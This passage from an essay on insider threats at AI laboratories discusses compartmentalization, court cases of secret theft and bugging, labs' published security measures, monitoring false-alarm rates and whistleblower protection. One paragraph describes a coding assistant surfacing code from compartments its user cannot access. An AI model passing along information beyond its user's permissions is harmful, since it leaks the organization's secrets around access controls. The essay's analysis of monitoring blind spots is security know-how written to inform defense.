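Compartments also affect how much know-how a group of departing engineers can take with them. Five engineers who each know a random tenth of the missing know-how together know about 41% of it. If all five come from the same compartment and know the same tenth, hiring the other four adds nothing, and the gain is only 12%. But a recruiter who understood the structure could hire one person from each of five compartments that don't overlap and get half of the missing know-how, slightly more than from the random group. Compartments therefore work much better against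 ordinary job moves than against targeted recruiting.

Access controls protect least against the most senior people. Someone has to decide how the data, the training recipe and the hardware fit together, and that person must know something about all three. A laboratory could carefully divide its secrets among hundreds of engineers and then lose a research director who knew most of those secrets.

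A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase creates another gap, because it may suggest code from a compartment that its user cannot open. The engineer copies no file and may not realize that she has learned a secret. The obvious remedy is to limit the assistant to its user's permissions, though this makes it less helpful for work that crosses teams.

### Three cases

TSMC's monitoring worked in the case of Chen Li-ming, who got secrets from former colleagues still at the company. It detected what prosecutors called "abnormal access" to confidential files, Bruyas reports, and TSMC filed a complaint on July 8, 2025. The engineers had photographed the files, and software that looked only for transfers could have missed this, but opening the files left a record.

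TSMC's monitoring worked, but late and perhaps incompletely. Chen had begun asking for information in the second half of 2023, 18 to 24 months before the complaint. Prosecutors also credited Chen himself with identifying one accomplice, Chen Wei-chieh, so the monitoring apparently had not led investigators to everyone.

Linwei Ding began copying Google's files in about May 2022. Google's tools missed most of the copying, and the company uncovered its extent only after a tip about his start-up in December 2023. Such a delay would matter even more for a training recipe than for a chip process, because catching the thief after 19 months might lead to a prosecution but would protect almost none of the recipe's value.

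In the third case, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on September 30, 2026. Federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer on the product team, of putting it there. He had no authority to enter the room, according to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere had recorded him near it about six times that month. OpenAI then added a camera inside, which the FBI says filmed him checking behind the television.

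Agents arrested Alfozan on October 9, and OpenAI fired him. Prosecutors say he had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself and his family for October 12, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. The trial will start on January 20, 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and the complaint does not explain why he might have wanted the recordings.

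OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer accused of planting a recording device had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. That offers reassurance about files but little about what someone might overhear. According to the Justice Department, the room regularly hosted discussions of proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). Executives' meetings also bring together information from different compartments, so one recorder there could defeat much of the separation between teams.

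OpenAI found the recorder about two days after it believes someone installed it, far faster than TSMC or Google responded. The complaint also says Alfozan had used an internal tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives worked. Behavioral monitoring could in principle detect such questions, but a new employee looking for a room might ask some of them too. The reports do not say that the questions raised an alarm before OpenAI found the recorder.

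### What laboratories say they do

Laboratories publish little about how they protect insights. Most of what they do publish is about weights.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a stricter security standard at Anthropic, with more than 100 controls. These include two-person approval for access to model weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. That limit would not delay the leak of a training recipe. The standard is also not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, though Anthropic can still monitor them.

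OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes temporary permissions for staff and a rule that more than one person must approve access to sensitive resources. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists restricting people's access to what they need as one of the security measures for more dangerous models. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had also started to divide projects into "tents". While the company was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office. Of these measures, this rule comes closest to limiting what staff can discuss and remember, although the account comes from the press and not OpenAI's own documents.

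Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses the security levels from RAND's earlier study of model weights and recommends higher levels as models become able to automate AI research. A high level for weights does not commit the company to the same level for insights, so it could keep its weights on heavily guarded servers while hundreds of people knew how it had trained the models.

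Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have many of the measures in levels 1 and 2. Outsiders cannot easily check this, and laboratories have good reason not to publish details that would help a thief.

### Do insider-threat programs work?

The evidence on whether access controls and insider-threat programs work is limited. Like the evidence from court cases, it comes mostly from people who were caught, and when a program deters someone from stealing, there is no case to count.

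Andrew Moore, Michael Hanley and David Mundie of Carnegie Mellon University studied past thefts for *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (2011) and found that many of the thieves had taken material within 30 days of leaving. The paper therefore recommends closer monitoring during that period, which costs little and avoids watching everyone equally.

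Reviewing only a departing engineer's last few weeks of activity would have done less in the best-known AI cases. Anthony Levandowski downloaded Waymo's design files 47 days before he resigned, though he exported a few more documents later. Linwei Ding finished uploading Google's secrets about eight months before he left. The Justice Department says he made a later download to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, but the secrets had left Google's network long before that. A laboratory would do better to keep its logs for a year or two and review them whenever someone with important access resigns.

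Insiders have leaked secrets from government agencies with more intrusive controls than any AI company is known to use. Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency both held security clearances and spied for well over a decade before their arrests in 2001. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified information online from 2022 until his arrest in April 2023. Colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need and taking notes, but an Air Force investigation found that some of them had deliberately failed to report all they knew. Better software would not have solved the problem of colleagues withholding what they had seen.

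Leakers are also rare, which makes even an accurate system produce mostly false alarms. Take a laboratory with 5,000 staff, of whom five are leaking secrets. Suppose that over a year its monitoring flags 90% of leakers and 2% of everyone else. It would flag

5 × 0.90 = 4.5 leakers and 4,995 × 0.02 ≈ 100 innocent people.

Suppose a laboratory has five leakers, and its file-monitoring program flags 90% of them along with 100 innocent people. Only about 4% of the people flagged would have done anything wrong. These rates are assumptions, and 90% is probably generous. If three of the five leakers used only what they remembered, file monitoring could not detect them, and the laboratory would catch about two leakers while still flagging 100 innocent people.

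The National Research Council did a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). In a workforce of 10,000 with ten spies, a lie detector sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, even on optimistic assumptions about its accuracy.

Supporters of monitoring reply that an alert is only a reason to look more closely. If an analyst confidentially checks the logs, clears 95% of the innocent people and wrongly clears 10% of the leakers, about five innocent people and four leakers remain, few enough to investigate fully. This argument holds if the first check stays confidential. If managers hear about every alert, or if an alert delays a promotion, monitoring will harm 100 innocent people a year.

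### Slower research

How much a laboratory should be willing to slow down depends on how much a typical leaver carries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued for locking down the laboratories, used a 10% slowdown as an example of an acceptable cost. A laboratory that works 10% more slowly loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. An engineer who knows half of what a competitor 12 months behind is missing saves it six months, so the slowdown would pay for itself if it prevented one such leak every

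6 ÷ 1.2 = 5 years.

If the engineer knew only a tenth, she would save the competitor 1.2 months, and the controls would have to prevent one leak every year.

This calculation favors the controls because it counts only the laboratory's lead over the competitor that would have received the leak. The laboratory also loses ground to every other competitor, and the public waits longer for useful results. People who want AI development to slow down would not count the delay as a loss.

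Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address worries about productivity by noting that a laboratory can save the stricter levels for its most sensitive insights. A few dozen people might work under strict rules on a major new training method while everyone else shares ideas freely. This is sensible, but researchers often can't tell which ideas are important until they have discussed them widely and tried them at scale.

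### Suspicion by nationality

Level 5's clearance rule would exclude foreign staff from the most sensitive work, whatever their conduct. That would be a severe loss for an American laboratory, because so many top researchers came from abroad. Some have since become citizens and could apply for clearance, but having relatives abroad can make it slow or difficult to get.

Suppose four of the five leakers in the earlier example were among 1,000 staff born in one country. The other 996 would still be innocent, and a program that watched only that group would miss the fifth leaker. Hanssen and Montes were both American citizens.

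The case against Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, shows how hard it is to interpret foreign ties. Prosecutors have pointed to his resources, his connections to Saudi Arabia and his frequent messages to a member of the royal family. In requesting bail, his lawyer said the government had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the request wrongly treated their investigation as finished, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). On November 24, a judge allowed his release on $1 million bail. 凤凰网 reports that the judge saw no imminent flight risk, while The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government.

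Whatever the jury decides about him, many innocent engineers also have family abroad, relatives in government and plane tickets to their home countries. Treating those facts as warning signs would put a large share of a laboratory's staff under suspicion.

Defenders of strict controls reply that some governments do pressure their citizens abroad, often through their families, and that ignoring this would leave those employees exposed. Level 4's rule on reporting relationships partly addresses this. It applies to everyone, and it could help an employee who is being threatened, provided the security team treats her as someone to protect. If she expects to lose her access for reporting a threat, she will probably keep quiet.

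### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can look much like a leaker. An engineer who believes her laboratory is hiding a dangerous test result might open files outside her normal work, copy a few and contact someone in government. Behavioral monitoring would flag the unusual access, and data-loss prevention would flag the copying. A unique marker in a document could identify her even if she had reported anonymously. Compartments could also keep her from seeing enough to realize anything was wrong.

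Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from level 2 upward, but describe it as a way to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders. An employee worried about the model itself would need broader protection.

The law gives some protection to employees who report concerns. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further for the largest developers. It requires them to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer whose job is to train models might not qualify.

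OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after checking it for sensitive material, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending its board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said that raising those concerns had not led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but it shows why the people who investigate leaks should not also control the channel for reporting danger. A laboratory could have an independent lawyer or a board committee run that channel and bar the security team from reading its messages. A dishonest employee could try to hide a leak among these few messages, but they would all go to the lawyer or committee responsible for reading them.
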